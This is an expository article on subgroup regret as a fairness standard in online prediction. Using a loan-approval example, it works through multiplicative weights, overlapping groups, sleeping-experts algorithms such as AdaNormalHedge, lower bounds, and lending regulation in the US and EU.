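# Subgroup regret as a fairness criterion in online prediction, and its cost in the number of groups and the time horizon

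## Online prediction, regret and overlapping groups

Online prediction is a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm makes a long series of decisions and must commit to each before it learns the outcome. Theorists judge such an algorithm by its regret, the amount by which its total loss exceeds that of the best fixed rule it could have followed. When the decisions concern people, an algorithm with low overall regret can still treat a particular group poorly, and most people belong to several groups at once, by age, sex or place of residence. Blum and Lykouris (2019), in *Advancing subgroup fairness via sleeping experts*, proposed the standard of subgroup regret, which requires an algorithm to keep its regret low on the members of every such group. How low that regret can be depends on the number of groups, their sizes, and whether the algorithm sees every outcome.

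### A lender and its applicants

A lender that decides on loan applications in sequence will serve as the running example. One applicant arrives in each round, and the horizon T is the total number of rounds, which is also the total number of people who arrive. In its simplest version a round has four steps, which Deng, Hsu and Liu (2024), in *Group-wise oracle-efficient algorithms for online multi-group learning*, set out in general form:

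1. An applicant arrives, and the lender reads the application, which shows the groups to which the applicant belongs.
2. The lender grants or refuses the loan.
3. The lender learns the true outcome, namely whether this applicant would repay.
4. The lender incurs a loss between 0 and 1.

The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. The lender can be wrong by granting a loan to someone who defaults or by refusing someone who would have repaid. By using losses between 0 and 1, the lender can count one kind of mistake as worse than the other.

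The lender decides by consulting N rules. A rule is any predictor whose advice the lender can follow, such as an income threshold, a credit-scoring model or a formula proposed by a consumer group. The literature calls rules "experts", although Blum and Lykouris point out that these experts need not have any special knowledge. In each round, the learner, which is the algorithm the lender runs, assigns each rule a probability, draws one rule using those probabilities and follows its advice. The learner's expected loss for the round is the average of the rules' losses, weighted by their probabilities.

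Online prediction drops the assumption, made in much of statistics, that people are independent draws from one fixed distribution, so next year's applicants may not resemble last year's. A recession may turn good borrowers into bad ones halfway through the sequence, and applicants may change their behaviour once they find out whom the lender favours. To cover all these cases, theorists let an imaginary adversary choose the losses. Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, allow the adversary to know even the learner's current probabilities, but not the result of the random draw. A guarantee against this adversary holds for every sequence of applicants.

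### Overall regret and multiplicative weights

Against such an opponent no learner can promise a small number of mistakes, since the adversary could settle each repayment by tossing a coin. A learner can promise to do nearly as well as the best of its rules. Its overall regret is

overall regret = Σ_t Σ_f p_t(f) · ℓ_t(f) − min_f Σ_t ℓ_t(f),

where p_t(f) is the probability of following rule f in round t, and ℓ_t(f) is that rule's loss. The first term is the learner's total expected loss. The second is the total loss of the single rule that turns out best once all T outcomes are in, which nobody could have picked out at the start. If overall regret grows more slowly than T, the average regret per applicant tends to zero.

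The random draw is essential because, without it, an adversary can make regret grow in proportion to the number of applicants. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) gives a short argument for this, adapted here to lending. Suppose the lender uses a deterministic procedure to choose between two rules, "grant everyone" and "refuse everyone", for each of T applicants. An adversary who knows the procedure can ensure that every applicant the lender accepts defaults and every applicant it refuses would have repaid, so the lender makes T mistakes. Exactly one of the two rules is right about each applicant, so the better rule makes at most T/2 mistakes. Regret is therefore at least T/2, and the average regret per applicant never falls below 1/2, however long the lender goes on learning.

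Multiplicative weights is the standard solution. *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method* (Arora, Hazan and Kale, 2012) analyses a version in which every rule starts with a weight of 1 and the learner follows each rule with probability proportional to its weight. After each outcome, the learner multiplies each rule's weight by 1 − ηℓ, where ℓ is the rule's loss in that round and η, the learning rate, is a positive number no greater than 1/2. A rule that often errs loses weight exponentially fast, but its weight never reaches zero, so it can recover if the other rules begin to fail.

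The proof of the guarantee follows the total weight of all the rules. This starts at N, and each round multiplies it by one minus η times the learner's own expected loss, so at the end it is at most N·e^(−ηL), where L is the learner's total loss. The total is also at least as large as the weight of the best rule alone, which is no less than (1 − η)^(L*), where L* is the total loss of that rule. Taking logarithms of both bounds gives L ≤ (1 + η)L* + (ln N)/η. Since L* is at most T, the choice η = √(ln N / T) yields

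overall regret ≤ 2√(T ln N).

For two rules and 10,000 applicants, the bound is 167 mistakes, or 1.7 per cent of all decisions. For a million applicants, it is 0.17 per cent of decisions. The bound grows slowly with the number of rules, rising by only 41 per cent from a thousand rules to a million.

The factor of 2 is larger than necessary. Gravin, Peres and Sivan (2016), in *Tight Lower Bounds for Multiplicative Weights Algorithmic Families*, showed that the worst-case regret of multiplicative weights is exactly √(T ln N / 2). However, Arora and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on the order of growth, √(T log N). In their argument, a fair coin toss decides the loss of each rule in each round. Every learner then has an expected total loss of T/2, but the best of the N rules typically finishes below T/2 by an amount of order √(T log N), and the learner cannot know in advance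 which rule that will be.

### A good average and a badly served minority

Overall regret adds up everyone's losses, and a small group contributes little to the sum. Suppose that 90 per cent of applicants belong to a majority whom rule A suits, and 10 per cent to a minority whom rule B suits. Among 10,000 applicants the two rules make these numbers of mistakes:

| | Majority (9,000) | Minority (1,000) | Everyone (10,000) |
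|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 450 | 400 | 850 |
| Rule B | 2,700 | 100 | 2,800 |

Rule A is much better overall. If the two kinds of applicant arrive evenly mixed, multiplicative weights with the learning rate above follows rule A more than 99 per cent of the time after about 3,000 applicants. It makes about 933 mistakes in expectation, so its overall regret is about 83, less than one per cent of decisions. On the 1,000 minority applicants, however, it makes about 287 more mistakes than rule B would have made.

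A longer sequence does not reduce the excess mistakes on the minority. With a million applicants in the same proportions, the excess rises slightly, from 29 to 30 mistakes per hundred members, while overall regret, the usual measure of success, falls to less than a tenth of one per cent of decisions. Rule B was on the learner's list throughout, and the outcomes the learner observed were enough to show that B was better for this group.

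This happens even though nothing in the example is adversarial. Ling and Ziani (2026), in *Fair Recommender Systems for Intersecting Groups*, prove a similar result for a platform whose users are independent draws from a fixed population. In the simplest case, two-thirds of users value only one item and the remaining third value only another. A policy that ignores group membership can obtain at most two-thirds of the available value in every round, no matter how much data it collects. Okoroafor (2026) raises the same concern about medicine in *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle*, observing that a model's average error over all patients is a poor guide to its error on older patients or on those of a particular clinic.

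Deng and colleagues remark that overall regret is a meaningful measure only if some single rule does well for everybody. The lender could instead be compared with the best rule for each individual applicant, but it may be unable to match that standard, because each applicant may apply only once. Comparing the lender with the best rule for each group sets a standard between these two.

### When groups overlap

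If the groups are disjoint, the lender can simply run one copy of multiplicative weights for the majority and another for the minority, each tuned to the size of its group. If T_g is the number of rounds in which the applicant belongs to group g, each copy has regret of at most 2√(T_g ln N) on its own group. In the example, the lender makes at most 158 mistakes on the majority beyond the 450 of the best rule for that group, and at most 53 on the minority beyond the 100 of the best rule for that group. The total is at most 761 mistakes, fewer than the 850 of rule A, so the lender's interests align with those of both groups.

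Real groups overlap, and then the remedy breaks down, as Acharya, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues (2023), in *Oracle Efficient Algorithms for Groupwise Regret*, explain. An applicant may be both young and from a rural area. The learner for young people and the learner for rural people may disagree about this applicant, and the lender can make only one decision. Take 2,000 young applicants and 1,000 rural ones, of whom 400 are both, and two rules with the following mistakes:

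| | Young, urban (1,600) | Young, rural (400) | Older, rural (600) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule C | 80 | 200 | 180 |
| Rule D | 480 | 40 | 60 |

Rule C makes fewer mistakes than rule D on young applicants as a whole (280 against 520) but more on rural applicants (380 against 100), so the two groups' learners settle on different rules. If the lender follows the young people's learner whenever an applicant is both young and rural, the lender makes about 260 mistakes on rural applicants, where rule D would have made 100. The rural learner's guarantee still holds, because it covers only the decisions that learner recommends, and the lender did not follow them for applicants in both groups.

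Giving precedence to the rural learner would have served both groups here, since rule D makes only 40 mistakes on the 400 people they share. In general, when two groups favour different rules, the lender can use whichever rule has the lower loss on their shared members for those members, and both groups still meet their standards. The two demands are therefore compatible. But the lender does not know in advance which rule has the lower loss, and with many groups it has to learn this for every combination of memberships.

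Such a combination defines an intersection, the set of people with exactly the same group memberships. Two groups create up to four intersections: people in both, in the first only, in the second only, and in neither. Each further group can split every existing intersection in two, so k groups allow up to 2^k. Ten groups allow 1,024, and twenty allow more than a million. The true number is often smaller because some memberships exclude each other. In a medical cost prediction task, Acharya and colleagues use seven groups: three age bands, two sexes, smokers and non-smokers. Seven groups allow up to 128 intersections, but only 12 can occur here because each person has one age band, one sex and one smoking status.

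Intersections never overlap, so the lender could go back to running a separate learner for each one, but each learner would then see very few people. With 10,000 applicants spread evenly over 1,024 intersections, each would have about ten. For two rules, the bound above permits about five excess mistakes on those ten people, so it guarantees very little. The weakness is not just an artifact of a loose bound. For the related problem of learning from a fixed sample, Sun, Chzhen and colleagues (2026), in *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning*, prove that fitting a separate rule to each intersection performs poorly when there are many groups, even though another method's excess error grows only logarithmically with their number.

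What the lender learns from each applicant also depends on the feedback. Under full feedback, it learns the true outcome after every decision, including refusals. Under one-sided feedback, also called apple tasting, it learns the outcome only when it predicts positive and grants the loan, so it must risk lending to people it would otherwise refuse in order to learn about them.

Earlier research on overlapping groups mostly used fixed data sets, in which every outcome is available from the start. In 2019 Blum and Lykouris extended this work to online prediction against an adversary, first with full feedback and then with one-sided feedback. They treated each group's rules as sleeping experts, which give advice only on members of that group, so they did not need a separate learner for every intersection of groups. With full feedback, their regret bound depends only logarithmically on the number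 of groups. With one-sided feedback, they proved three guarantees, none of which is the strongest for every group.

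## Subgroup regret as a standard of fairness

### The definition

Subgroup regret is overall regret restricted to the members of one group. Blum and Lykouris write G_t for the set of groups to which the person in round t belongs, and F_g for the set of rules against which group g measures the learner. The subgroup regret of g is then

Reg(g) = Σ_{t: g ∈ G_t} Σ_f p_t(f) · ℓ_t(f) − min_{f ∈ F_g} Σ_{t: g ∈ G_t} ℓ_t(f).

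Both sums over t cover only the rounds in which a member of g applies, and the benchmark is the rule in F_g that turns out best for those people. In the earlier example of 10,000 applicants, the minority's subgroup regret is about 287.

The standard requires Reg(g) = o(T_g) for all groups at once, so the regret per member must tend to zero as the group grows. The bound for a separate learner with two rules, 2√(T_g ln 2), meets this requirement. It allows at most 5.3 excess mistakes per hundred members in a group of 1,000 and 0.53 per hundred in a group of 100,000. The minority's regret fails the requirement because it stayed at 29 or 30 excess mistakes per hundred as the sequence grew longer. The standard gives little protection to a group of a few dozen people, because no learner can determine from so few members which rule suits them.

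The set F_g may be the lender's whole list of rules, or it may include rules that the group or a third party has designed for the group's members. The lender can include its own interest by adding a group that contains everyone, with the lender's preferred rules as that group's set.

Regret can also be negative. If the lender in the example of young and rural applicants uses rule D for all rural applicants and rule C for the rest, it makes 160 fewer mistakes on young applicants than the best single rule for them, so the regret for young applicants is −160. The regret for rural applicants is zero.

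Subgroup regret protects only the groups that someone has listed. Blum and Lykouris cite an example from Kearns and colleagues in which a classifier passes separate tests for gender and race discrimination but discriminates heavily against Black women. Subgroup regret has the same gap unless the list includes combinations of gender and race. Adding combinations increases the number of groups, k, which is one reason it matters how fast the regret bounds grow with k.

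### A better rule as evidence, and the option of leaving

Blum and Lykouris call a decision rule unfair to a group, relative to a family of rules, if some other rule in the family performs significantly better on that group. They say the better rule "witnesses" the unfairness. In the lending example, rule B witnesses the unfairness of following rule A for everyone.

Under this definition, anyone who complains of unfairness must also show that the lender could do better. A complaint based on unequal approval rates requires only statistics about the lender's past decisions, and it does not establish whether any available rule would have served the group better. A witness establishes this and gives the lender a better rule to adopt. But somebody has to build that rule, and a group that lacks the data or expertise may have no witness even though the lender serves it badly. One-sided feedback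 makes this harder, since nobody knows whether the applicants the lender refused would have repaid.

The same guarantee can be read as a form of individual rationality, the game-theoretic condition that no participant would do better by leaving a mechanism. Blum and Lykouris treat each group as a single player whose loss is the total loss on its members. The player can stay with the common lender or leave and run its own predictor using the rules in F_g, for example by founding a lending agency for its members alone. If subgroup regret is o(T_g), the gain per member from leaving tends to zero. The definition has to allow some gain because the common lender needs time to learn.

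This comparison favours the breakaway agency because it assumes the agency uses the rule that turns out best in hindsight. A real agency would start out knowing no more than the common lender and would have regret of its own, so a group that weighed its actual prospects would have even less reason to leave than the definition implies.

Individual rationality in this sense applies to groups, not to individual people. The standard can be met even if the lender repeatedly misjudges one member, as long as the group's total is low enough. This reading also covers only the group's decision to stay or leave. It does not address incentive compatibility, which concerns whether a group could gain by hiding some of its rules from the lender and depends on the algorithm.

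### Parity, equalized odds and minimax loss

Most definitions of group fairness compare groups with one another. Demographic parity requires the same share of positive decisions in each group, so a lender would have to approve the same percentage of majority and minority applicants. Equalized odds requires each group to have the same false negative rate, which is the percentage refused among applicants who would repay, and the same false positive rate, which is the percentage approved among applicants who would default. Subgroup regret instead compares each group's treatment with the best treatment available to that group.

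Even a perfect predictor can violate demographic parity. Suppose that 80 per cent of the majority and 60 per cent of the minority would repay, and that the lender predicts every outcome correctly. Its predictions satisfy equalized odds and leave no group with positive regret, but its approval rates differ by 20 percentage points. With 9,000 majority and 1,000 minority applicants, achieving parity with the fewest errors means granting loans to 200 minority applicants who will default.

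A third alternative, minimax group loss, looks only at the group that fares worst. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, define the goal as a model, possibly a random mixture of simpler models, whose largest group error rate is as small as possible. The rules of the earlier example show how these standards differ:

| Policy | Mistakes on the majority (9,000) | Mistakes on the minority (1,000) | Total |
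|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A for everyone | 450 (5%) | 400 (40%) | 850 |
| Each group's best rule | 450 (5%) | 100 (10%) | 550 |
| Equal error rates, at the lowest level possible | 900 (10%) | 100 (10%) | 1,000 |
| Smallest worst-group error from one random mix for everyone | 1,882 (20.9%) | 209 (20.9%) | 2,091 |

Subgroup regret selects the second row. The lender has no rule with an error rate below 10 per cent for the minority, so it can equalize the error rates only by raising the majority's from 5 to 10 per cent, for example by using the unsuitable rule B for a randomly chosen fifth of majority applicants. This adds 450 mistakes for the majority without helping the minority. Equalized odds has the same problem for each kind of error separately. If the lender cannot lower the minority's false negative rate, it can equalize the two groups' rates only by refusing more majority applicants who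 would have repaid.

Blum and Lykouris consider such levelling down indefensible when every group wants accurate predictions. In their example, a hospital may treat a minority less accurately because it has too little data about them, and a requirement of balance could then lead it to deliberately treat the majority worse. Diana and colleagues make a similar case about models that predict which children are at risk of abuse at home. Most families in such a data set are disadvantaged, so raising one group's error rate without lowering another's cannot count as redistribution from rich to poor.

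Minimax loss avoids some of this harm. The minimax solution makes the highest group error rate as low as possible, so no group can have a higher error rate than it would under a solution that equalizes errors. However, the minimax criterion ranks solutions only by that highest rate. If the lender may treat the two groups differently, the second and third rows of the table are both minimax solutions, although the third makes 450 needless mistakes. Diana and colleagues therefore also study a version that minimizes overall error subject to a cap on every group's error.

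If all groups share one list of rules, low subgroup regret is a more demanding standard than minimax fairness, which minimizes the highest group error rate. Under any fixed random mix of the rules, a group's error rate is an average of the rules' error rates on that group, so it cannot be lower than that of the group's best rule. In the limit, a learner with vanishing subgroup regret does at least as well as the best rule on every group. It therefore does at least as well as the minimax mix on every group, and its highest group error rate is no higher than the mix's.

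One serious reply on behalf of parity is that people do not always want an accurate decision. A defendant wants to be released even if the court is right to expect another offence, and Blum and Lykouris accept that balance criteria are useful in such cases. They argue that lending is different because a small loan can do significant harm to a borrower who fails to repay it. That is plausible for some loans, but many applicants would disagree about their own. If the members of a group want credit regardless of how accurately the lender predicts repayment, they will compare lenders by approval rates, and a lender with zero regret may still lose them. The argument from individual rationality then fails, because it assumes that applicants and lenders share an interest in accuracy.

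A group can have low regret and still suffer high loss. Suppose that the best available rule for the minority errs on 30 per cent of its members, while the best rule for the majority errs on 5 per cent. A lender that applies each rule to its own group has zero regret for both, because no available rule would do better for either group. Subgroup regret therefore does not reflect the fact that the minority's error rate is six times the majority's. The gap may exist because nobody collected the information that would predict repayment by members of the minority.

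A requirement of equal error rates would detect this disparity, but the lender could comply only by making the majority's decisions worse. Comparing groups is therefore more useful here for diagnosing inequities than for constraining individual decisions. Blum and Lykouris acknowledge that balance criteria can reveal inequities whose remedies are "often non-algorithmic and need policy changes". The lender might, for example, gather better data on the minority or commission a new rule. Adding that rule to F_g would make the standard for that group stricter.

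### A loss on which overlapping groups cannot agree

So far, false positives and false negatives have counted equally. But a group with few creditworthy members can have a low overall error rate even if the lender refuses nearly all of those members. Such a group might reasonably care about the two error rates separately and ask the lender to minimize their unweighted average. A learner can do this for a single group, or for several groups that do not overlap, by giving each applicant a suitable weight. Blum and Lykouris prove that it can be impossible when groups overlap.

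Their example has two groups, here called X and Y, with 100 members each, including 20 who belong to both. The 80 people who belong only to X would all repay, and the 80 who belong only to Y would all default. Each of the 20 shared members has a 50% chance of repaying, so on average ten repay and ten default. Nothing in their applications helps predict who will repay.

Each group has its own rule. X's rule grants loans to the 80 people who belong only to X and refuses the shared members. It refuses ten of the 90 members of X who would repay, a false negative rate of 1/9, and all ten who would default, a false positive rate of zero. The average of the two rates is 1/18. Y's rule refuses the 80 people who belong only to Y and grants loans to all the shared members. It accepts ten of the 90 members of Y who would default, a false positive rate of 1/9, and all ten who would repay, a false negative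 rate of zero, so the average is again 1/18.

A single lender serving both groups can get every decision right outside the overlap. It cannot tell good borrowers from bad among the shared members, so it can only choose the probability p of granting them a loan. In group X, the false positive rate is then p and the false negative rate is (1 − p)/9, so their average is (1 + 8p)/18. In group Y, the false positive rate is p/9 and the false negative rate is 1 − p, so their average is (9 − 8p)/18. The two averages sum to 10/18 for every p, whereas under the groups' own rules they sum to 2/18.

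| Shared members | Average of the two rates, X | Average of the two rates, Y | Error rate, X | Error rate, Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse all (p = 0) | 1/18 | 9/18 | 10% | 10% |
| Grant at random (p = 1/2) | 5/18 | 5/18 | 10% | 10% |
| Grant all (p = 1) | 9/18 | 1/18 | 10% | 10% |

Whatever the lender does, one group scores at least 5/18, five times its score under its own rule. Blum and Lykouris state a slightly weaker bound of 1/4, which follows from a shorter argument. If p is above 1/2, X's false positive rate is above 1/2, and otherwise Y's false negative rate is at least 1/2. Half of either rate is at least 1/4. More data would not help, because the lender already knows everything about the two populations. Blum and Lykouris extend the result to the larger of the two rates and to any fixed weighted average of them, except one that counts only one of the rates, because a lender can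 reduce that rate to zero by granting everyone or refusing everyone.

The conflict arises because the groups contain different proportions of people who would default. X has only ten such members, so one loan to a defaulter raises its false positive rate by 1/10 and its score by 1/20. It has 90 members who would repay, so refusing one of them adds only 1/180 to its score. A bad loan thus worsens X's score nine times as much as a wrongful refusal. In Y the proportions are reversed, so a wrongful refusal worsens the score nine times as much as a bad loan. The same objective therefore favors one decision about the 20 people for X and the opposite decision for Y.

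In the same populations, both groups have zero regret under the plain error rate for every value of p. Any treatment of the shared members makes ten mistakes among them on average, which is 10 per cent of each group, and each group's own rule also makes ten. A group's error rate is its false positive rate multiplied by its share of defaulters, plus its false negative rate multiplied by its share of repayers. Weighting by these shares makes a mistake about a person count equally in every group that person belongs to, whatever each group's make-up.

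A lender can still treat one kind of mistake as worse than the other, as long as it does so for everyone. Suppose that a bad loan counts as a loss of 1 and a wrongful refusal as a loss of 0.2. Refusing all the shared members then gives each group an average loss of 2, while granting them all loans gives each group a loss of 10, so refusal is better for both. If the loss from a decision about a person does not depend on that person's group, the rule that is better on an intersection is better there for every group that contains it. Subgroup regret therefore needs a common loss and cannot accommodate groups that weigh the two kinds of mistake differently.

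### Group membership at the moment of decision

A lender can satisfy every group in this way only if it knows which groups an applicant belongs to before it decides. Two people with the same income and credit history may then receive different decisions because one is young and the other is not. Many people consider this unfair in itself, and for some characteristics it is illegal. A defender of the method can answer that ignoring membership is not neutral either, because a single rule for everyone tends to fit the largest group. If a lender has only rules A and B to choose from and does not know each applicant's group, it can lower the minority's error rate only by raising the majority's.

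Diana and colleagues see an advantage of minimax fairness in that the trained model need not take protected attributes as inputs, since using them can be illegal in fields such as credit and insurance. Training still requires group labels, because the procedure repeatedly raises the weight of the groups with the highest error. A model without protected attributes as inputs can use income, debts and other permitted information to recover some of the accuracy lost by leaving out group membership. How much it recovers depends on how well that information separates applicants who need different rules.

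In the United States, Regulation B limits which applicant characteristics a lender may consider. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, writes the regulation to implement the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, a creditor may not consider race, colour, religion, national origin or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction, unless other law permits or requires it. A learner that switches between rules according to an applicant's race or sex would therefore break the regulation in ordinary lending, even if switching made its decisions more accurate for every group.

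The law treats age more leniently. A creditor may use it as a predictive variable in a statistically sound scoring system, provided that being 62 or older does not count against an applicant. The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.6*, describes a system with one scorecard for applicants in their twenties or younger and another for everyone else. This is very close to giving young applicants their own set of rules. It is less clear whether an algorithm that draws its rules at random and changes their weights after every outcome would qualify as a statistically sound scoring system. A lender using such an algorithm would also have to check that the weights never shifted towards a rule that penalizes applicants who are 62 or older.

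The regulation does not list place of residence as a forbidden characteristic, so a lender could in principle treat rural applicants as a group. According to the same commentary, a neutral criterion becomes unlawful if the lender designs or applies it as a proxy, intending to favour or disfavour people with a protected characteristic. Postcodes chosen to stand in for race would be one such proxy.

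On 22 April 2026, the CFPB issued a rule that changed other parts of the regulation. According to the agency's summary in *12 CFR Part 1002*, the rule removed the "effects test" and stated that the Act does not recognize disparate-impact liability, meaning liability for a neutral policy because of its discriminatory results. It also narrowed special purpose credit programmes, which allow lenders to reserve credit for people who would otherwise not get it. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.8 Special purpose credit programs*, for-profit lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible, but the ban does not cover non-profit programmes or those authorized by statute. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, according to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report to Congress by its audit office, the GAO.

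The change matters here because subgroup regret, like the effects test, concerns the results of decisions. Regulation B still restricts what information a lender may use, but it no longer holds the lender responsible for unintended results. On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers sued to overturn the changes. Rouzer (2026) reported the suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs. It is the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. A victory for the plaintiffs could restore the effects test, but lenders still could not consider race or sex in ordinary credit scoring, because the suit does not challenge that prohibition.

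The European Union's new consumer credit law, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council on credit agreements* (2023), sets different limits on the data lenders may use. Under Article 18, lenders must assess creditworthiness from information about a consumer's finances and economic circumstances, and this information may not include the special categories of data defined in EU privacy law, such as ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Article 19 also forbids lenders to process such data when they find it in a credit database. Age and sex are not special categories, but a lender would still have to show that they were relevant and necessary, and other equal-treatment law may restrict their use.

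These rules took effect on 20 November 2026, according to Πιτσιλλούδης's report for the Cyprus News Agency, *Κανόνες της ΕΕ ενισχύουν την προστασία των καταναλωτών στις πιστώσεις* (2026). A directive applies to lenders through national legislation, and at the start of October the European Commission gave 16 late member states two months to transpose it, according to Jornal Económico's *Bruxelas dá dois meses a Portugal e outros 15 membros para transpôr* (2026).

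Where the law bars a lender from using group membership in its decisions, the lender may still be able to measure subgroup regret afterwards. This is harder for American lenders because they generally may not ask applicants about protected characteristics, although the FDIC, a federal bank supervisor, lists exceptions such as monitoring for compliance with fair lending law. Regulation B also allows lenders to use some otherwise forbidden information to test themselves. Such an audit could show that a better rule exists for a group, but the lender would then have to find a way to improve its decisions for that group using only the information the law lets it consider.

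## Full feedback: a sleeping expert for each rule and group

Blum and Lykouris use a single learner instead of separate ones for young and rural applicants, so the guarantee covers the decisions the lender actually makes. The learner's rules are sleeping experts, and it may follow an expert only in rounds when that expert is awake. Researchers developed the idea in the 1990s to combine rules that each specialize in one kind of task.

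The learner's aim is to keep the following quantity low for every sleeping expert h:

sleeping regret(h) = Σ_{t: h awake} (L_t − ℓ_t(h)),

where L_t is the learner's expected loss in round t and ℓ_t(h) is the loss of h. Rounds in which h is asleep do not count, so the learner has to match a rule for rural applicants only when a rural applicant arrives.

### From rules and groups to sleeping experts

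The reduction has three steps:

1. For each rule in the lender's general list F, create a sleeping expert that is awake in every round.
2. For each group g and each rule in F_g, create a copy of the rule that is awake only when the applicant belongs to g.
3. Run a sleeping-experts algorithm on the whole collection, which contains N = |F| + Σ_g |F_g| experts.

In the example of young and rural applicants, rules C and D each produce three sleeping experts, one for everyone, one for young applicants and one for rural applicants, so N is six. An applicant who is both young and rural wakes all six. A young urban applicant wakes four, and an older urban applicant wakes only the two experts for everyone.

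The rural copy of rule D is awake exactly when a rural applicant arrives. If the learner has low sleeping regret against this copy, it makes at most a few more mistakes on rural applicants than rule D would. A single global copy of rule D would not be enough, because low regret against it would limit the learner's extra mistakes only over all applicants combined. In general, the subgroup regret of a group g equals the largest sleeping regret among the copies made for g, so a bound on the sleeping regret against every copy also bounds the subgroup regret of every group.

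### One update of AdaNormalHedge

For the third step, Blum and Lykouris use AdaNormalHedge, an algorithm that Luo and Schapire introduced in 2015. It stores two numbers for each sleeping expert, both starting at zero. In each round in which the expert is awake, let r be the learner's expected loss minus the expert's loss. The regret counter R adds up r, and the scale counter S adds up its absolute value. Neither changes while the expert is asleep. The two counters determine a potential and a weight:

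Φ(R, S) = exp(max(0, R)² / (3S)),

w(R, S) = ½ · [Φ(R + 1, S + 1) − Φ(R − 1, S + 1)].

The learner follows each awake expert with probability proportional to its weight.

Suppose the first applicant is young and rural, and that rule D is right and rule C is wrong. All six experts start with the same weight, so the learner follows each with probability 1/6 and has an expected loss of 1/2. Each copy of rule D did better than the learner by 1/2, so its regret counter rises to 0.5, while the counter for each copy of rule C falls to −0.5. The scale counter is 0.5 for all six. The new weights are 0.324 for each copy of rule D and 0.029 for each copy of rule C, so the learner will follow rule D for the next applicant with probability 0.92.

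The second applicant is young and urban, and this time rule C is right. The learner's expected loss is 0.92. The four awake experts update their counters, while the two rural copies keep theirs:

| Sleeping experts | Regret counter R | Scale counter S | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule C, global and young copies | 0.42 | 1.42 | 0.160 |
| Rule D, global and young copies | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.264 |
| Rule C, rural copy | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.029 |
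| Rule D, rural copy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.324 |

If the third applicant is also young and urban, the learner follows rule D with a probability of 62 per cent. The probability is 76 per cent for an older rural applicant, because rule D's mistake was not recorded for the rural copies.

In the first two rows the regret counters are equal, but rule D has the larger weight because its scale counter is smaller. The same advantage gets more weight when it comes from smaller ups and downs. An expert whose regret counter falls to −1 or below has a weight of zero, but its counters still change whenever it is awake, so its weight can become positive again.

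Unlike multiplicative weights, AdaNormalHedge has no learning rate to set. A good rate would depend on the size of each group, which the lender may not know before the first applicant arrives. AdaNormalHedge doesn't need the group sizes in advance because its scale counter tracks how much has happened while each expert was awake.

### The guarantee for each group

The proof tracks the total potential of all the experts, much as the proof for multiplicative weights tracks the total weight. In every round, the learner's expected loss is the average of the experts' losses weighted by their probabilities, so the values of r, weighted the same way, sum to zero. An expert's weight is roughly the rate at which its potential rises with R, so the rises in some experts' potentials almost cancel the falls in others'. The total starts at N, and the small remainders add up so slowly that after T rounds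 it is at most N·B, where B grows only logarithmically with T.

No single potential can exceed the total, so exp(R²/(3S)) ≤ N·B for any expert with positive regret. Taking logarithms gives R ≤ √(3S(ln N + ln B)). A copy made for group g is awake in T_g rounds, and each of them adds at most 1 to S, so S is at most T_g. Hence

subgroup regret of g ≤ √(3T_g(ln N + ln B)).

The term ln B grows like log log T, and theorists usually omit it. Omitting it gives Blum and Lykouris's theorem, which bounds subgroup regret by O(√(T_g log N)) for every group at once and overall regret by O(√(T log N)).

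A separate learner for one isolated group also has a bound proportional to the square root of T_g. Handling overlap therefore only replaces the logarithm of the number of rules with the logarithm of N in the bound. In the example with six experts, ignoring constants, the bound is about 42 excess mistakes on the 1,000 rural applicants, compared with the 160 the lender made when it gave precedence to the young people's learner.

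The number of groups matters little. Ten rules and ten groups, one of which contains everyone, give N = 100. With ten rules and 1,000 groups, N is 10,000 and the bound is only 41 per cent higher. The size of the group matters much more. For N = 100, again ignoring constants, the bound gives:

| Group size T_g | Excess mistakes allowed | Per hundred members |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 215 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 68 | 6.8 |
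| 100 | 21 | 21 |

The constant 3 under the square root would raise all these figures by 73 per cent. Even when the lender sees every outcome and no group interferes with another, it learns more slowly about small groups, because the guarantee for a group depends almost entirely on how many of its own members have applied. If a group makes up one per cent of applicants, the lender needs a million applicants in total before the bound for that group falls to about two mistakes per hundred members.

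The lender can also add rules after it has started. Blum and Lykouris treat a new rule as an expert that was asleep in all earlier rounds. Suppose a consumer group finds a better rule for rural applicants after 5,000 of them have applied. The lender adds a rural copy of the rule, and from then on the learner does nearly as well on them as the new rule does. The guarantees for the other groups still hold, with N now including the new copy. Because all experts start with equal weight, the lender doesn't need to know in advance how many rules people will propose.

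### What many groups cost when applicants are independent

The bound contains the square root of log k, where k is the number of groups. Sun and colleagues prove that this dependence cannot be improved in general, even if applicants are drawn independently from one population and the learner sees a sample of n of them before making any decisions. They measure excess error, which is a predictor's error rate on a group minus that of the group's best rule. This corresponds to regret per group member.

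In their construction, adapted here to lending, the application form has many yes-or-no questions. For each question, the people who answer yes form one group and the people who answer no form another. The only two rules are "grant everyone" and "refuse everyone". A single question is informative: those who answer yes repay slightly more than half the time, and those who answer no slightly less. The learner has to find this question, but in any finite sample some of the useless questions will look informative by chance. The strongest of these false patterns grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of questions. If the real pattern is no stronger, the learner will often miss it. With a probability of at least 1/4, some group then has an excess error of at least

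(1/64) · √(log(2k) / n_g),

where n_g is the expected number of its members in the sample. The constant is small, so the result says more about how the error grows with k than about how large it is. It limits online learners too, because anyone could run an online learner on a sample and average its decisions to obtain a predictor of this kind.

The dependence on group size, n, can improve, however. At the usual rate of 1/√n, a sample ten times as large reduces a group's excess error to about a third. Sun and colleagues give a condition under which the error falls as 1/n, so the same increase reduces it to a tenth.

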